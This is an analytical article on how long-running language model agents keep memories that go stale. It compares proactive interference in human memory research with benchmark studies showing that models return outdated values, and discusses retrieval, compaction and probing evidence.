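# Stale memories and interference in long-running language model agents

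## How agents keep memories and how those memories go stale

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. A language model agent is such a model working in a loop. It reads a task, calls a tool such as a search engine or a command line, reads the result, and decides what to do next. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Some agents now work for weeks across many separate sessions and build up notes on the systems they work on, the instructions people have given them, and the solutions that worked.

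Much of a long-running agent's usefulness in its third month comes from its notes. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant without notes that rereads the same files every Monday and retries the exact fix that crashed the build on Friday. But facts change and permissions lapse, and a note usually looks the same afterwards. A stale memory is a record that was right when the agent wrote it but is now out of date or does not apply to the current task.

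Suppose an operations agent has looked after an online booking service for three months, deploying new versions, restarting whatever has crashed and answering engineers' questions. The service's database started on a host machine called db-1, and engineers have since moved it to a new host four times, so it is now on db-5. In the fifth week, during an outage, an engineer also told the agent to push one urgent fix without running the tests. The agent noted all of this. This morning someone asks it to deploy a routine update, for which it needs the current host and ought to run the tests.

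### What the model reads and what it has to look up

The context window is all the text a model can read at once when it produces its next token. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 have a window of a million tokens, which has to hold instructions, messages, tool results, tool descriptions and the model's own output. A million tokens is the length of several long novels, but an agent that reads server logs all day can fill the window. Outside the window, the model has only what training stored in its weights, which includes nothing about db-5.

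Inside the window, the model draws on earlier text through attention. For each new token, it computes a relevance score *s* for every earlier token, turns the scores into weights by the formula *w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ), and takes the weighted average of the information at those positions. The weights are all positive and sum to one, so giving more weight to one line leaves less for the others. Suppose the window holds only the five host records, and all five score equally against the question of where the database is. Each gets a fifth of the weight, so four fifths goes to hosts that are out of use. Real models do much better, because they run many attention computations side by side and in many layers, and can learn to score a corrected line higher. The example only shows that an old line takes weight from a new one just by being in the window. Anthropic calls a coarser effect "context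 rot", in which accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows.

Because windows fill up and sessions end, agents also keep records outside the model, in a memory store. Retrieval means choosing which records to copy into the window. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the store is a folder of plain text notes. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever is less, at the start of every session. The model opens the other files when it needs them.

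Larger stores mostly rely on similarity. An embedding model turns each record into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar vectors. The software turns the request into a vector too and returns the few records whose vectors are closest to it. Du points out that this finds the most similar records, when the agent needs the most useful ones. The notes "the database is on db-1" and "the database is on db-5" differ by one character, so their vectors will probably be almost identical, and plain similarity doesn't account for which note came later.

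*Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory from retrieval-augmented generation and long-context modelling, roughly as follows. Retrieval-augmented generation, where a model looks up documents before it answers, concerns finding information, while long-context modelling concerns capacity. Memory involves decisions over time about what to store, when to update it, how to resolve conflicts and what to delete. A system can therefore have a very large context window and good search but no procedure for retiring an outdated memory.

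Compaction replaces a long history with a shorter summary so that work can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes the procedure as of May 2026. When the input passes a threshold, 150,000 tokens by default, the model writes a summary of the conversation, and on later requests the interface drops everything before that summary. The default prompt calls for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc", but contains no instruction to identify which learnings still hold.

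Summaries also lose information. Du imagines an agent with 50 interactions a day, whose first week has gone through at least three rounds of summarising, and argues that a rare instruction such as "never call the production database directly" tends to be gone by the third. The example is hypothetical, not measured, but Claude Code's documentation includes a related warning that an instruction given only in conversation may disappear at compaction, whereas the program rereads the project's main instruction file from disk.

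### The life of one memory

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, describe agent memory as three operations on a store. Formation turns raw experience into candidate records. Evolution merges the candidates into the store, and may resolve conflicts or discard records. Retrieval selects records for the current step. The agent's next action then depends on its observations, the retrieved records and the task. Du uses much the same loop and stresses that the agent's actions determine what it writes next, so one bad record can cause trouble for many steps.

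To keep a memory, an agent first has to notice something worth saving. Claude Code saves notes about the user, about corrections and approaches the user has confirmed, about ongoing work and decisions, and about where to find outside information. It skips whatever it can work out from the code. If an engineer mentions that the database has moved to db-3, the agent can save the note "database host: db-3". If another team moves the database again overnight and tells nobody, the note becomes wrong, but nothing in the agent's history shows it. However well the agent keeps its notes, it would have to check the database's current host to find the error.

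The agent next writes the memory, before it knows what anyone will ask. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "write-before-query barrier". The detail the agent is most likely to lose is the date in the host example and the scope of the permission in the tests example. It can shorten "skip the tests for this urgent fix" to "skipping tests is fine", which was never true.

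Memories can also go stale because of when and how the agent writes them. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, the company's coding agent Codex updates its memories in the background once a conversation has been idle for a while, so the store temporarily lags behind the latest change. OpenAI's software kit for building agents extracts notes from each conversation and later consolidates them. If a conversation is too long, according to OpenAI, the kit keeps the beginning and end but cuts text from the middle, so a correction an engineer made there may never reach the store.

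Once written, a record stays the same while the facts it describes change, and this is probably how most memories go stale. Claude Code's memory files stay until the user or the model edits or deletes them, though the program stamps a note with the time of its last change, which gives a later reader some idea of its age. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a similar store that developers can add to their own agents, recommends periodically deleting files that have not been read for a long time. That would not delete the host record, because the agent opens it every day.

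Staleness also spreads from one record to others. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, give the example of a user who moves from Sydney to San Francisco. The move makes the stored address out of date, along with the restaurant suggestions and commuting assumptions that depended on it. Similarly, a backup schedule that the agent worked out for the disks on db-3 can remain long after somebody corrects the host name.

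A stale record can affect the model's answer once it is retrieved. The db-3 note matches the topic of the query, so a similarity search will tend to find it, which is why Wang and colleagues hold that relevance alone cannot solve the problem. If the search returns db-3 and misses db-5, the model sees only the wrong answer. Some designs bring in old notes very early. With Anthropic's memory tool, for example, the interface automatically adds an instruction for the model to view its memory directory before doing anything else.

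Once the record is in the context window, the model reads it alongside all the other text. The same trouble arises without a memory store when the old fact appears earlier in a long conversation. Duke University's course page *Managing Context in Coding Agent Conversations* tells students to consider starting afresh when Codex keeps referring to an old assumption. Anthropic says that if two instructions in Claude Code's files contradict each other, the model "may pick one arbitrarily".

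Finally, the agent acts, and it can fail here even if every earlier step went right. *STALE* (2026) is a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which new information implicitly overturns an old memory, with 1,200 questions about them. Its main finding is that a model that recognises a memory as outdated does not necessarily apply the update. Models were also highly susceptible to questions that assumed the old fact. So the operations agent might correctly name db-5 when an engineer asks for the host, but still deploy against db-3 when told to "deploy against db-3 as usual".

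From outside, all of these failures look alike: the agent used the wrong host. Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark, AgingBench, partly to tell them apart. They put the same questions to an agent under three conditions:

- The agent works as normal, with its own notes and its own retrieval.
- A perfect retriever searches the agent's own store, and returns the right record together with its competitors, without marking which is which.
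- The agent receives the relevant passages of the original history, again with the competitors, so that neither its note-taking nor its retrieval plays any part.

If a perfect retriever fixes the answer, the fault was in retrieval. If only the original passages fix it, the agent lost or garbled something when it wrote the memory. If neither does, the model had the evidence and misused it. Zhu and colleagues applied this test to ten memory systems and six models, over timelines of 50 to 200 sessions, and found that the same wrong answer can need different repairs. They also found that as updates pile up, accuracy collapses on questions that depend on the whole sequence of changes, such as what the host was before the last move or how many times it moved. This happened even with the full history in the context window, which suggests that larger windows won't solve the problem.

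### Leftovers that do harm

The operations agent has two different problems. Its notes on db-1 to db-4 are superseded facts, which were once correct but no longer are for any deployment. The permission to skip tests is still an accurate record of what an engineer allowed in week five, but it doesn't cover today's job. Procedures often have this second problem, such as a build command that belongs to another project or a fix for a fault that only resembles the present one. A record planted by an attacker differs from both because it was false from the start.

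This division lines up fairly well with a published taxonomy. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELDA*, reviewed 55 studies and sorted the ways in which agents fail into 36 types, three of which concern memory:

- Outdated memory: the agent retrieves an entry that was once valid, but the task, the environment or the user's situation has changed since.
- Misaligned memory recall: the agent reuses an entry that resembles the current input but comes from a task with incompatible goals or assumptions. In one case that they cite, an agent navigating city streets reused a memory from a simulation-only driving task and committed safety violations.
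- Memory poisoning: the store holds misleading, invalid or malicious content. This includes attacks, and also honest rubbish such as hallucinated outputs and unfiltered logs of failed plans.

Zhou and colleagues use "stale" only for outdated entries, but here it also covers misaligned ones. Deliberately planted memories are a security problem, with an opponent who adapts to each defence, and are not covered here.

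Outdated and misaligned memories need different handling. When a fact is superseded, there is or could be a newer record, such as one of db-5, and a system that compares the two can mark the older one. The system should probably not delete the older record, because, as Wang and colleagues note, it remains the correct answer to a question about the past, such as which host the service was using during the outage.

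No later message replaces or contradicts the permission to skip tests, because nobody thinks to say afterwards that an exception was a one-off. A system that looks for contradictions will therefore miss that the permission has lapsed. Only the circumstances in which it was granted show this, and they are easily lost when the memory is written or compacted. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey of persistent agents, warns that poorly governed memory accumulates both "stale assumptions" and "misleading procedural habits". These are separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the other.

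Both problems differ from catastrophic forgetting, in which further training changes a neural network's weights and wipes out what it had learned before. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the addition facts for the number one, then on those for two. After a single round of the new training, it could no longer answer the old problems properly. The operations agent has nearly the opposite problem. Its weights stay the same from one session to the next, and its old knowledge is intact and keeps turning up.

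### Three findings about human memory

Since the 1890s, psychologists have studied how old learning interferes with new learning, and three of their findings might apply to agents.

- Proactive interference: earlier learning makes later learning harder to recall. (The reverse, in which later learning makes earlier learning harder to recall, is retroactive interference.)
- Cue overload: a cue, meaning the question, name or situation that prompts a memory, works less well the more memories are attached to it. The number of facts attached to one cue is its fan.
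- Retrieval-induced forgetting: recalling some items makes related items that were not recalled harder to recall later.

Each effect suggests a fairly definite prediction about the operations agent. If proactive interference carries over, the agent's wrong answers should mostly be former hosts rather than random ones, and they should be more common after the fourth move than after the first. Cue overload should depend on how many records match "database", whether or not any of them are out of date. An agent with one correct host on file for each of forty services could still mix them up, and Zhu and colleagues treat this kind of interference as separate from failures to keep up with change. Retrieval-induced forgetting would mean that constantly looking up the address of db-5 makes its neglected backup schedule harder to find. It is not obvious how that could happen in a folder of files,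 where reading one file doesn't change the others.

All three call for caution. Han and colleagues use terms from the study of human memory only as vocabulary, and warn against taking them as evidence that a model's memory is equivalent to a person's. A person who gives an old telephone number and an agent that connects to an old host make similar mistakes, possibly for unrelated reasons. A test of the analogy is whether the human findings predict which errors agents make, when they make them, and what reduces them. Predicting the timing and the remedy is a much harder test than predicting the type of error, since anyone would guess that agents will sometimes connect to old hosts.

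## Proactive interference in people and in language models

Of the three findings, proactive interference most closely matches the operations agent's accumulation of old host names. In *Interference theory*, a history of the field, MacLeod traces it to two papers that John Bergström published in 1893 and 1894. Bergström timed people as they sorted 80 cards into piles by the word or picture on each card. They then sorted the reshuffled deck with the piles in new places. The second sort took considerably longer, and people often put cards where the piles used to be. People barely slowed down when the second deck had different words or pictures, so tiredness couldn't explain the slowdown.

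Later psychologists mostly used pairs of words. In the AB–AC design, people first learn a list that pairs each cue A with a response B, say table–river. They then learn a second list that pairs the same cues with new responses C, say table–candle. Proactive interference is how much worse they recall "candle" than a control group that learned only the second list. Retroactive interference is how much worse they recall "river" than a group that learned only the first list. The agent's notes have the same form, with "database" as the cue and db-1 to db-5 as successive responses.

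In 1957 Benton Underwood showed how large proactive interference could be. He compared every study he could find in which people learned a final list and recalled it 24 hours later. The more lists people had learned beforehand, the less they remembered of the last one. Psychologists had almost always tested volunteers who had already learned several lists, so Underwood concluded that they had overstated the normal rate of forgetting, perhaps threefold.

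Five years later, Keppel and Underwood found the effect over seconds instead of days. People saw three consonants, counted backwards so that they couldn't rehearse them, and tried to recall them. One earlier trial was enough to impair recall. In one experiment, recall at the longer delays levelled off at 99% on the first trial but at 58% by the third.

Delos Wickens and colleagues then found that switching to a new category of words relieves proactive interference. In the standard version of their experiment, people have three trials with words from one category, such as fruit, and recall gets worse each time. On the fourth trial, some people get more fruit and others get a new category, such as animals. Recall of the animals returns almost to the level of the first trial, according to Malmberg, Criss and colleagues (2012). Wickens reported in 1970 that changes of meaning gave considerable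 relief, while superficial changes such as word length usually gave none.

In a 1972 experiment, Gardiner, Craik and Birtwistle gave people three sets of outdoor games to remember, followed by a set of indoor games. Those who weren't told about the switch showed no relief from interference. Telling people about it improved their recall of the last set, even when they were told only after they had finished studying. This suggests that at least part of the interference occurs when people search memory, and that a label given after study can still narrow the search.

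Repeatedly overwriting one value is closer to a working memory task. Oberauer and Vockenberg (2009), in *Updating of working memory*, had people remember several letters or patterns, each in its own position, and replace them with new ones up to 20 times in a trial. People took in an old item faster when it returned to its old position than when it appeared in a different one, so some memory of the overwritten items must have survived. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2013), in *Removal of Information from Working Memory*, treat removing outdated items as a separate step in updating. When that step fails, the items left behind tend to be recent ones. Vockenberg (2006), in *Updating of Representations in Working Memory*, describes a study in which people asked to recall the last few items of a list often mistakenly gave the ones just before them.

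People can also partly forget on request. In a 1965 experiment, Muther showed people 20 items and told them they could forget ten. They remembered the other ten considerably better than people who had to remember all 20, but not as well as people who saw only ten.

If language models behave like people, the two predictions already made for the operations agent should hold, along with two about remedies, which are the harder test:

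- Wrong answers should mostly be old-value errors, meaning earlier values of the right variable.
- These errors should become more common as earlier values accumulate, perhaps only up to some limit.
- A change of subject or task between the old material and the new should relieve the problem.
- An instruction to forget the old values should help, though not as much as never having seen them.

### A stream of updates

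Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, ran the first controlled test of proactive interference in language models. They prompt the model to act as a secretary and keep track of keys, which are categories such as "visual art", "tools" and "landform". The model then reads a stream of updates. For example, visual art might be set to Braque, then tools to plunger, then visual art to Pollock. At the end, the model has to give the latest value of every key. The main experiment used 46 keys with between 3 and 400 values each, for up to 18,400 updates, shuffled so that no key appeared twice in a row. The right answer is always a key's last value, so in principle the model has little to search for.

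The models ranged from 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to more than 600 billion, and included versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. Accuracy fell in all of them, and the decline was roughly log-linear:

accuracy ≈ *a* − *b* log *n*

Here *n* is the number of values per key, and *a* and *b* depend on the model. Each doubling of *n* lowers accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, so accuracy falls about as much between 10 and 20 values as between 100 and 200. The largest models started with perfect accuracy and still did fairly well at 400 values. Models in the next size group also started with perfect accuracy, but all except one had fallen to zero at 400.

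The order of the updates also affected accuracy. When Wang and Sun presented them in a strict sequence instead of shuffling them, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold that varied by model, then dropped abruptly to almost zero.

Wang and Sun, citing Oberauer and Vockenberg, say that beyond a certain point, more old values do little further harm to people's recall, whereas the models showed no sign of such a plateau. I would not put much weight on this comparison, because the human experiment stopped at 20 updates, Wang and Sun describe no human participants of their own, and few people could keep track of 46 changing values over 18,400 updates.

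The models made different kinds of errors as old values accumulated. With few old values, wrong answers tended to be values from just before the right one, much like the human mistakes that Vockenberg describes. With more, the wrong answers came from further back, and a few had never been in the stream. At the highest loads, the models invented many of their answers, and a substantial share of the remaining errors were among the first few values in the stream.

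The first two predictions roughly hold. But the operations agent has only five host names on file, and harm on this scale takes far more. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026), a later test of the same kind, found an average accuracy of 94% with three values per key. Four clearly recorded database moves should rarely confuse a large model that has them all in its context. But a value that changes every hour, such as the load on a server, would reach 300 entries in under two weeks.

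### Whether length is to blame

Adding updates to a stream also makes the text longer, so Wang and Sun tried to separate the effects of updates and length. They fixed the stream at 46 keys with 125 or 350 values each, and varied only how many of the keys the model had to track and report. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick got nearly everything right when it had to report two keys, and less than 5% right when it had to report all 46. The length of the text didn't depend on how many keys the model had to report, so length can't explain the fall. Accuracy fell in much the same way when they lengthened the stream by adding keys.

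It is less clear that proactive interference explains it. Each key had as many old values when the model reported two keys as when it reported 46, and only the number of answers changed. Another possible explanation is output interference, in which, as MacLeod explains, recalling some items makes it harder to recall others afterwards. The result for two keys may be more useful in practice, since Llama 4 Maverick picked out the latest of at least 125 values with hardly an error. An agent that needs one host name before a deployment is in a similar position, but one that has to write a status report on every service at once is much more likely to make mistakes.

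In another experiment, Wang and Sun kept the number of updates at 20 and made the values longer by running words together. When values went from one word to ten, every model's accuracy fell below 40%, and at 40 words nearly all of them were close to zero. They compare this to people's difficulty in remembering long words, and argue that more keys, more updates and longer values all use up a single limited capacity. But the models had to reproduce each string exactly, and longer strings leave more room for copying errors, which could account for much of the drop.

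### Telling a model to forget

Wang and Sun then tried five additions to the prompt, most of them placed shortly before the end of the stream:

- an instruction to forget all previous updates to a particular key
- an instruction to pay close attention to the updates that follow
- a statement that the text stream has ended and a new session is beginning
- a request that the model first work out which part of the text matters
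- a mock exchange, with a question about the current values, a fabricated reply from the model, and a new request that introduces the remaining updates

Only the mock exchange made much difference. The instruction to forget improved accuracy by less than ten percentage points at 100 updates, and made GPT-4.1 mini worse. Errors also shifted to cluster around the instruction. Models often gave the values immediately before it, as if mentioning those values had made them more prominent. When the prompt asked models to work out what mattered, they correctly answered that the values they needed were at the very end, but they were no better at producing them.

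Extra reasoning didn't help much either. Wang and Sun compared four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with their ordinary counterparts. Three of the four reasoning models performed no better than their counterparts, or performed worse. Wang and Sun could test the reasoning models only up to about 100 updates, because beyond that the models ran out of room for their output.

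The mock exchange improved every model's accuracy. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it did after 30 to 45 without it, although accuracy still declined as updates accumulated. Wang and Sun point out that the method makes the model disregard everything before the break, so it is poorly suited to tasks that need some of the earlier material.

The fourth prediction therefore fails, at least for models of early 2025. A plain instruction to forget helps people but barely helped these models. The third prediction is harder to judge. A mock exchange is arguably a change of task, but so is an announcement that a new session has begun, which had almost no effect. One possible explanation is that chat models learn from conversations in which a reply ends one request and a new message starts the next, so a boundary between messages may affect them more than a sentence inside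 one.

Wickens changed the material itself, which neither prompt does. The equivalent would be a key whose values switch halfway from, say, painters to numbers. Neither Wang and Sun nor Chattaraj and Raj ran that experiment, so whether models get release from interference in the sense that people do is still an open question.

### First values against latest values

Wang and Sun finished testing on 5 May 2025. Chattaraj and Raj extended the method to newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, and added a second question. They used 46 categories with between 3 and 300 values each, and asked for either the latest value in each category or the first. The interference is proactive if a model fails on the latest value and retroactive if it fails on the first. They asked both questions after identical streams. They tested 54 models, of which 39 completed every level.

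Recall of the first value averaged 96% with 50 values per category, 73% with 100 and 25% with 300. Recall of the latest value fell from 94% with three values to 3% with 300. To summarise each model's results, Chattaraj and Raj calculate an endurance score, which is the area under its accuracy curve on a logarithmic scale:

*E* = ∫ *A*(*N*) d log₁₀(*N* + 1), from *N* = 3 to *N* = 300

*A*(*N*) is the percentage of correct answers with *N* values per category, and a perfect model would score about 188. All 39 models scored higher on the first value than on the latest. The average gap was 69.5 points, which is 1.73 times the standard deviation of the gaps (hence *d* = 1.73). These are a few of the scores:

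| Model | First value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162.5 | 123.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 156.1 | 120.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 139.8 | 126.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 126.1 | 1.0 |

Newer models are not reliably better at this. GPT-5 scored lower on the latest value than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several years older. Claude 4.5 Opus was nearly balanced, and its score of 170.3 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 91% over the whole logarithmic range. The seven highest scores for the latest value all belong to Claude models, including the small Claude 3.5 Haiku. Chattaraj and Raj attribute the weakness to the transformer architecture that all these models share. Architecture can't fully explain it if one developer's models suffer so much less, and training probably matters a good deal. Neither test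 includes the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

Some of the scores are inconsistent. GPT-5 recalled only 38% of first values at the top level of 300 values, yet it has the same first-value score as o1, which recalled 100%. Even if GPT-5 had been perfect up to 200 values, the drop at 300 would have limited its score to about 182. Five models from three developers also share a first-value score of exactly 162.5, which is unlikely for independent measurements.

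The latest-value score of 22.0, which o1 and o4-mini share, is also odd. It is exactly what a model would score if it answered everything correctly with three values per category and nothing correctly with ten or more. Yet o1 had no trouble recalling the first of 300 values, so it may have failed to report the latest of ten for a reason other than interference, such as running out of room for its answer, as Wang and Sun found with reasoning models. Chattaraj and Raj conclude that reasoning models excel at recalling first values and do poorly on the latest, but the claim about latest values needs checking.

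These oddities are too small to remove an average gap of nearly 70 points, but the design may have inflated it. Chattaraj and Raj describe a stream that opens with the first assignment for all 46 categories, followed by the shuffled updates. A model can therefore find every first value in one block, while the latest values are scattered. Some of the models also had context windows of only 8,000 tokens, too small for a stream of 13,800 entries. If the software cuts off the end of an overlong prompt, the first values remain and the latest ones are lost. The main comparison leaves out models with incomplete results, which may have removed the worst cases of this truncation.

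With 200 or more values per category, a model's accuracy on the latest value tended to be either above 85% or below 5%, depending on which random stream it received. Averaging near-perfect and near-zero sessions can produce a smooth decline even if no single session shows one. The split also resembles the sudden collapse that Wang and Sun saw with unshuffled updates. If agents behave the same way, passing a test on one log is weak evidence that an agent will pass on the next.

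### Whether people show the reverse

Chattaraj and Raj describe their result as the opposite of the usual human pattern, in which new learning disrupts old (retroactive interference) more than the reverse. They cite MacLeod for this, but his account is more qualified. Melton and von Lackum found in 1941 that retroactive interference was stronger, and McGeoch and Underwood found a weaker version of the same pattern in 1943. But in 1948, Underwood had people learn two lists in quick succession and tested them after different delays. After five hours, they recalled more of the second list. After two days, they recalled both lists equally well, because they had forgotten some of the second but no more of the first.

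So the human asymmetry depends on when people are tested, and proactive interference becomes more important with time. By 1957 Underwood thought it was probably the main cause of everyday forgetting. Wixted (2004) observes that psychologists now typically say both kinds of interference may be important, though they have no agreed theory of either. Chattaraj and Raj acknowledge that the stronger kind varies with the experiment.

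Old text in a context window stays unchanged while more text accumulates after it, so a two-day delay has no clear equivalent there. The fairest comparison is probably with people tested immediately, and for them the claim of a reversal is reasonable.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested people and models on the same material in *M³Eval*. They joined two similar videos end to end and asked about a small visual detail in one of them. Questions about the second video test for proactive interference from the first, and questions about the first test for retroactive interference from the second. People answered 95% of the proactive questions correctly and 75% of the retroactive ones, which supports the view that retroactive interference is stronger than proactive interference in an immediate test. The paper doesn't report how many people were tested.

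Five of the nine systems in the comparison did better in the proactive order, as people did, and four did worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64% in the proactive order and 55% in the retroactive order, and GPT-5.4 scored 44% and 40%. The mixed results conflict with the universal pattern that Chattaraj and Raj report, but most of the gaps are small. Each order had 55 questions, so GPT-5.4's gap is two questions.

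There is also reason to doubt that these scores measure interference in models. Huang and colleagues argue that most errors come from the competing video, because models often chose an answer that described it. But two of each question's three wrong options came from that video, so blind guessing among the wrong options would produce such an answer two times in three. Gemini's errors were close to that rate, with 17 of 25 in the retroactive order and 13 of 20 in the proactive order.

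Most of the models also received only 96 frames for each pair of videos. The source videos average nearly 54 minutes, so a typical pair would yield roughly one frame a minute, and a brief detail could easily be missing from the frames. Gemini received a frame every two seconds and did best. Finally, showing the interfering video twice should have increased interference, but accuracy improved. The human results are informative, but the model results probably reflect limited vision at least as much as limited memory.

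### Disagreements about size, position and invention

Wang and Sun found that larger models resist proactive interference better. Across 30 open models, size predicted their own version of the endurance score (*p* = 0.005), while context window length did not (*p* = 0.886). Together, size and context window length explained 26% of the variation in that score. Wang and Sun compare the effect of size with the finding that people with greater working memory capacity suffer less from proactive interference. Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained 49% of the variation in scores for the first value but only 6% for the latest, and concluded that more parameters don't help with proactive interference.

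Wang and Sun have the better evidence on this point. They left closed models out of the analysis because the developers don't publish the models' sizes. Chattaraj and Raj used estimated sizes, one of which gives GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, 2.5 trillion parameters, the same as GPT-5. Such errors would tend to hide a real relationship with size. Chattaraj and Raj's sample also contains many mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so their total size overstates their effective capacity.

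Larger models don't consistently score higher. The smallest model in each of the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 families has the lowest latest-value score. But the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 57.2, against 87.1 for the 70-billion-parameter version. A very small model is probably a bad choice for tracking a changing value, and among larger ones, testing the particular model is wiser than relying on its size.

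The two papers also disagree about which old values models wrongly return. With few updates, Wang and Sun found that errors clustered among the values just before the right answer, whereas Chattaraj and Raj found that they came mostly from the beginning of the stream. But Chattaraj and Raj's finding comes from streams with three values per category, where a wrong old value can only be the first or the second. In their longer streams, the average position of the errors moved towards the middle, which could result from random choice among the old values or from a mixture of very early and very late ones. Wang and Sun's position-by-position breakdown is more informative than this average. It suggests that an agent with a short history is most likely to go back to the previous host, and that the original host becomes a more likely mistake when the history is very long.

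The studies disagree more sharply about invented values. Wang and Sun found that models often invented values at high loads, but Chattaraj and Raj sorted 9,753 wrong answers about the latest value and found that only 0.2% were invented. Old values from the right category made up 56.1%, and values from a different category made up 0.7%. In 42.5%, the model gave no value at all.

Part of the difference may come from the models, since Wang and Sun included several very small ones. Chattaraj and Raj also discarded any session in which they could extract answers for fewer than half the categories, which may well have excluded the worst breakdowns. I expect invented answers to be rare in a capable model under a moderate load, but neither paper settles this.

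The 0.7% figure is better evidence about the mechanism. A model that picked values at random from the whole stream would pick from the wrong category 45 times out of 46. These models kept the link between a category and its values, and lost track only of which value came last. More than 97% of their wrong answers showed no sign of doubt. For the operations agent, using an outdated value is worse than inventing one, because a made-up host name will usually fail to connect, while db-3 may still be running and accept the deployment.

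## Why a model picks an old value when the new one is in view

A model that answers with an old value may have lost the current value during processing, or it may still have the current value and answer with another. In 1966, the psychologists Tulving and Pearlstone drew a similar distinction for people, between information available in memory and information a person can retrieve when needed. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, tested which of the two happens in language models. They built a benchmark called Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM), in which a program sets every value, the order of the updates and the correct answer, so they could sort each wrong answer by where in the text it came from.

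### Updates against length

Their simplest test reassigns one variable several times in a list padded with unrelated lines. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, almost never failed when the variable had no earlier values. With two old values, it was right on 91% of 20-line prompts and 70% of 80-line prompts. With eight, those figures fell to 51% and 38%. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable, and the other two were values of something else in the text. Longer prompts therefore reduced accuracy only when there were old values to confuse with the new one.

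With eight old values, 44% of the wrong answers were the most recent old value, compared with 12.5% if the choice among the eight were random. Qwen never answered with the first value. These results fit Wang and Sun's account of short histories better than Chattaraj and Raj's.

Stronger models can pick the current value after many more updates. With 64 old values in a 320-line prompt, GPT-4o made seven errors in 50. In a harder test with 256 old values, it gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, even when the prompt asked it to reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reason at length, answered all 36 correctly, and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed two. To check their labels, Guo and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra read 50 dialogues with one or four old values each, and it gave the right value every time.

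GPT-5 did poorly in Chattaraj and Raj's test, but it had to report 46 values at once there and only one here. For a single, plainly stated value, the problem looks close to solved in recent reasoning models.

Question format also affects which errors a test can detect. On ICF-Bench, an independent benchmark of changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 70% whether it answered freely or chose from options. But answers based on old preferences made up 82% of its errors in free answers and only 29% in multiple choice. An agent writes a deployment command as a free answer, so a multiple-choice test could badly understate how often it will use an old host.

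### Logs that a model has to replay

Guo and colleagues also report failures in much newer models. They wrote logs of 2,048 operations on 16 slots, each holding one parcel or software build. Each operation moves the contents of two, three or four slots around in a cycle, and only operations marked as committed and in production count. The models had to say what a given slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. In nine of its 22 failures, Opus ran out of room for its output. When the prompt listed the final contents of every slot, both models answered all 40 correctly.

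Guo and colleagues treat this as the same error persisting in frontier models, but the task is different. The log gives each slot's contents only at the start, so the model has to work out later contents by following a chain of moves. In one failure, Opus traced 210 moves backwards correctly, then stayed at one slot when it should have gone to another. At that rate, a full chain has about 280 moves, and a model that traced each move with 99.8% accuracy would reach the correct answer only about 57% of the time.

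All 13 of Opus's completed wrong answers named an item the slot had held earlier. Almost any wrong answer would have done so, because there are only 16 items and the slot's contents change hundreds of times, so nearly every item has been in every slot. The same result would be more informative in a simple list of updates. The logs are good evidence that models struggle to rebuild a state from its history, but weak evidence about how they choose between stated values.

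In a small follow-up, Sol solved all four of the pilot logs it had previously failed once the researchers inserted an accurate list of the slots' contents before the last 512 operations, which suggests a remedy. Models also did well when the updates were explicit. In 24 procurement and scheduling scenarios with changing requirements, four reasoning models each chose the best action on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts. The remaining answers were unusable or missing, and none were choices based on old requirements. For the operations agent, keeping a line that states the current host is much safer than inferring the host from three months of migration logs.

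### What a probe can read

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a hidden state, a long vector of numbers, for every position in the text. Researchers can train a separate simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from those vectors. If the probe succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the vectors contain the fact in a fairly accessible form.

Guo and colleagues used 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes preferences about meals, music or ways of learning, with 21 possible values in all. They trained a probe to predict the current value from the model's final layer at the position where the answer begins. On dialogues where the model answered with an old value, the probe gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. The same probe trained on shuffled labels scored 3.2% to 6.4%, which is about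 chance. After an adjustment for prompt length, the probe's scores were about seven points lower on these errors than on correct answers, so the information about the current value is a little weaker but mostly still present.

This is good evidence for availability. It doesn't show where the answer goes wrong, because the probe learned from the correct answers and may use a pattern that the model ignores. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example. Suppose a model always scores answer A at 0, and scores answer B at −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model always answers A, but the right answer can always be worked out from B's score. So even the final output scores can contain the right answer every time the model gets it wrong.

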